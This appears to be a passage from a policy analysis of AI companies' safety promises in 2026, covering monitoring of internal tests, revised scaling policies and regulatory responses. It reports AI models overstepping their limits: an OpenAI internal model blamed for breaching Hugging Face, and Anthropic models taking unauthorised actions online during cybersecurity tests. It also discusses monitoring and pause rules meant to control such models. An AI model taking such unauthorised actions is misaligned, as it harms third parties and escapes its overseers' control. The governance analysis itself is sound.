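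OpenAI's conduct after the incident was better. It disclosed its role on 21 July, a day after making the connection, and promised a technical report "in the coming weeks" (OpenAI, 2026), which appeared on 26 August. It also let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records and publish their own findings, although the groups called their investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

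It is less clear what a law would have added. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI mainly blames, which it never intended to release. A duty like California's to report incidents within 15 days would have applied only after the damage, and OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly sooner than that.

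A more useful law would have required companies to monitor internal tests and to give someone clear authority to stop them. OpenAI adopted similar rules afterwards, and now requires monitoring whenever models at this level use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A legislature might not have thought of these rules before July 2026, but it could now stop OpenAI from dropping them.

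### The employees' emails

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The article, which Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), drew on emails the newspaper had seen. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

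Independent researchers also told the newspaper they had found flaws that exposed OpenAI employees' internal messages and others that would have let them read ChatGPT users' conversations. They said the company at first disregarded their reports.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them and acted promptly when outside researchers reported flaws. He accepted that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some AI development, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the article.

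The emails are strong evidence that executives knew of a concern about monitoring, and OpenAI's own report confirms that monitoring was missing from the tests that went wrong. But the public accounts don't establish that the employees were writing about those tests or models, so they can't prove that acting on the emails would have prevented the break-in. The accounts do show the same pressure to meet launch dates that safety staff described in 2024.

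### Anthropic's incidents and its conditional claim

Anthropic had argued that it did not immediately need to pause for safety reasons as long as its guardrails were followed. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. On 1 September it revealed that it had since paused some tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by then.

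The pauses don't strictly contradict the earlier claim, which depended on the guardrails being followed. In one of the incidents, an outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Such a claim is of little use to a lawmaker unless someone can check that the guardrails are being followed while the work is under way.

Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. The company also said it would work with METR on an independent review. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses at both companies to an open letter on slowing AI development, which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed in July.

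### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new policies for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

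| Change in version 3.0 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Implied promise to pause if risks could not be kept acceptable | Dropped |
| Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights | Weakened from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Case that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Dropped, with a higher threshold for research ability |
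| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Kept |
| Reports on overall risk every three to six months | Added |
| Public list of safety goals | Added, but not binding |
| Serious effort to match rivals' better safeguards at a similar cost | Added |

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. They disliked the new version at first but came to prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

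In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that one company might be unable to build some of the planned safeguards alone, and that the federal government had done little about AI safety. It also argued that the world might be no safer if Anthropic stopped while less careful rivals continued. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) that the company had hoped its unilateral promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this "hasn't materialized as of yet".

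Part of this explanation supports regulation. If a company can keep a promise only when its rivals do the same, a law that binds all of them could make the promise possible to keep. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own logic should have led it to push harder for such a law. Transformer concluded more bluntly that voluntary commitments "simply won't work". This goes too far, because although Anthropic did not keep the promise that could have forced it to stop, it says the same policy led it to develop filters against chemical and biological misuse, and it kept those.

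The revisions continued, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Frequent revision may be sensible for a technology that changes this quickly, but it means that lawmakers who cite a company's framework should check that the version is current.

OpenAI had loosened its own framework earlier. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Those promises limit the clause, but OpenAI still decides whether to use it.

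Clauses of this kind make the companies' promises depend on one another. If one developer drops a safeguard, the others may be allowed to weaken theirs without breaking their own policies. Several similar frameworks are therefore less reliable than they look, because one company's decision could weaken them all.

### A safety report that came late

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, including safety test results. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report. The company said that the release was experimental, that it would publish a report when the model became generally available, and that it had already tested the model for safety.

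A short report appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous abilities. Google later added more detail. Google could argue that it had not broken its 2023 promise, which set no deadline. But people were already using the model, whatever the company called the release, so the report came too late to help them decide whether to trust it. A law could easily have fixed this by requiring the report by the day of release.

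### Promises kept at a cost

A company that lets outsiders test its model risks having them publish embarrassing findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access for one test and reported that it took unauthorised actions online, according to Axios. Government testing that produces such a finding is more credible than testing that only ever produces reassuring results, but it doesn't give the tester power to delay a release.

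Holding back a finished model also costs a company money. According to a timeline in The Next Web, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public in 2026, then released it within the same six months. The company gave up revenue for a time, but nobody could have relied on the model staying private for long.

Anthropic's most notable recent sacrifice was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company mainly wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident, or credible concern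 about one, prompted the decision.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision is also striking because only nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause and weakened its promise of stronger security. A company can evidently act with more restraint than its policy requires. But because the policy did not require this delay, outsiders had no reason to expect it, and they still have no reason to expect another.

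Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that the six-week delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, favours a full pause, so it has some reason to find smaller steps inadequate, and its forecasts are very uncertain.

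Those two or three days don't measure how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. Nobody outside the company has yet shown how much security or alignment improved.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later models. Lifland expects this experiment to matter more. If the wait applied throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

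The public evidence for the training delay comes mainly from Anthropic. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's could help answer that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief says the company has begun working with such evaluators (Amodei, 2026).

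In the same essay, Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. He does not present the delay as a reason to avoid regulation. Anthropic's voluntary steps are meant to show that such rules are workable, much as early adoption does in Denicolò's model.

The five tests give mixed verdicts on the main claims.

| Claim | Existence | Effect | Coverage | Durability | What a law would have added |
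|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will test new models rigorously (2023) | Yes | Unknown for GPT-4o | Good for major releases, as far as is known | Under pressure from launch dates | Minimum time or outside approval |
| OpenAI monitors its internal models (before July 2026) | Yes | Apparently good where used | Missed the tests that went wrong | Stronger since, but reversible | Monitoring of internal tests and authority to stop them |
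| Anthropic will not proceed without adequate safeguards (2023) | Yes, with an exception | Better filters against misuse | One company, though others copied parts | Dropped after 29 months | The same duty for rivals |
| Google will report on new models' safety (2023) | Yes, but 22 days late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Little for early users | Thin on dangerous abilities at first | Not settled by one case | A deadline and minimum contents |
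| Anthropic will delay pretraining (2026) | Probably | Small on timing, unknown on security | One stage of work at one company | Runs until at least January | The same delay for rivals |

### What insiders said in autumn 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The three said the stated reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers.

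Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and denied sharing company secrets. Korbak, the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, said he was fired over how he communicated with METR and received nothing in writing. Wang said the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

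OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said it still planned to bring in evaluators. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not "terminate employees for raising concerns".

An outsider can't tell which account is right without the underlying records. A company must be able to protect confidential information, and evaluators can't work if employees are afraid to talk to them. Altman's promise will be easier to judge than the firings, because METR and similar groups can report whether their access grows or shrinks.

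Other safety staff left by choice. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. At Anthropic, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that neither company was acting responsibly. NPR reports that the Hugging Face incident contributed to his decision to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

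Current employees had doubts as well as former ones. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

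Staff who resign or speak to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and "many employees" is imprecise. But they are worried about the systems they know best, and Anthropic partly agreed with them in its answer. The Hugging Face incident supports their concerns, since OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Lawmakers should therefore be wary of any assurance that covers only the products on sale.

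### The FTC's subpoenas

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had begun investigating that summer and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. State officials are also investigating. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face incident, and others asked it to preserve documents.

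The request for documents on safeguards suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies said with what they did. But public reports of the inquiry don't identify any statement that the agency considers false, and a subpoena is only a demand for evidence. The FTC can also act against unfair practices even when they involve no false claim.

If the FTC does pursue a deception case, it will have to show that a misleading claim was likely to affect customers' choices, as it does in cases about websites' privacy policies. That may be difficult with the Hugging Face incident, because the main victim was another company and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The flaws that researchers say could have exposed ChatGPT users' conversations are closer to the FTC's usual work. It would be harder to link a promise about catastrophic risk, written mainly for governments and researchers,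 to anyone's decision to buy a subscription.
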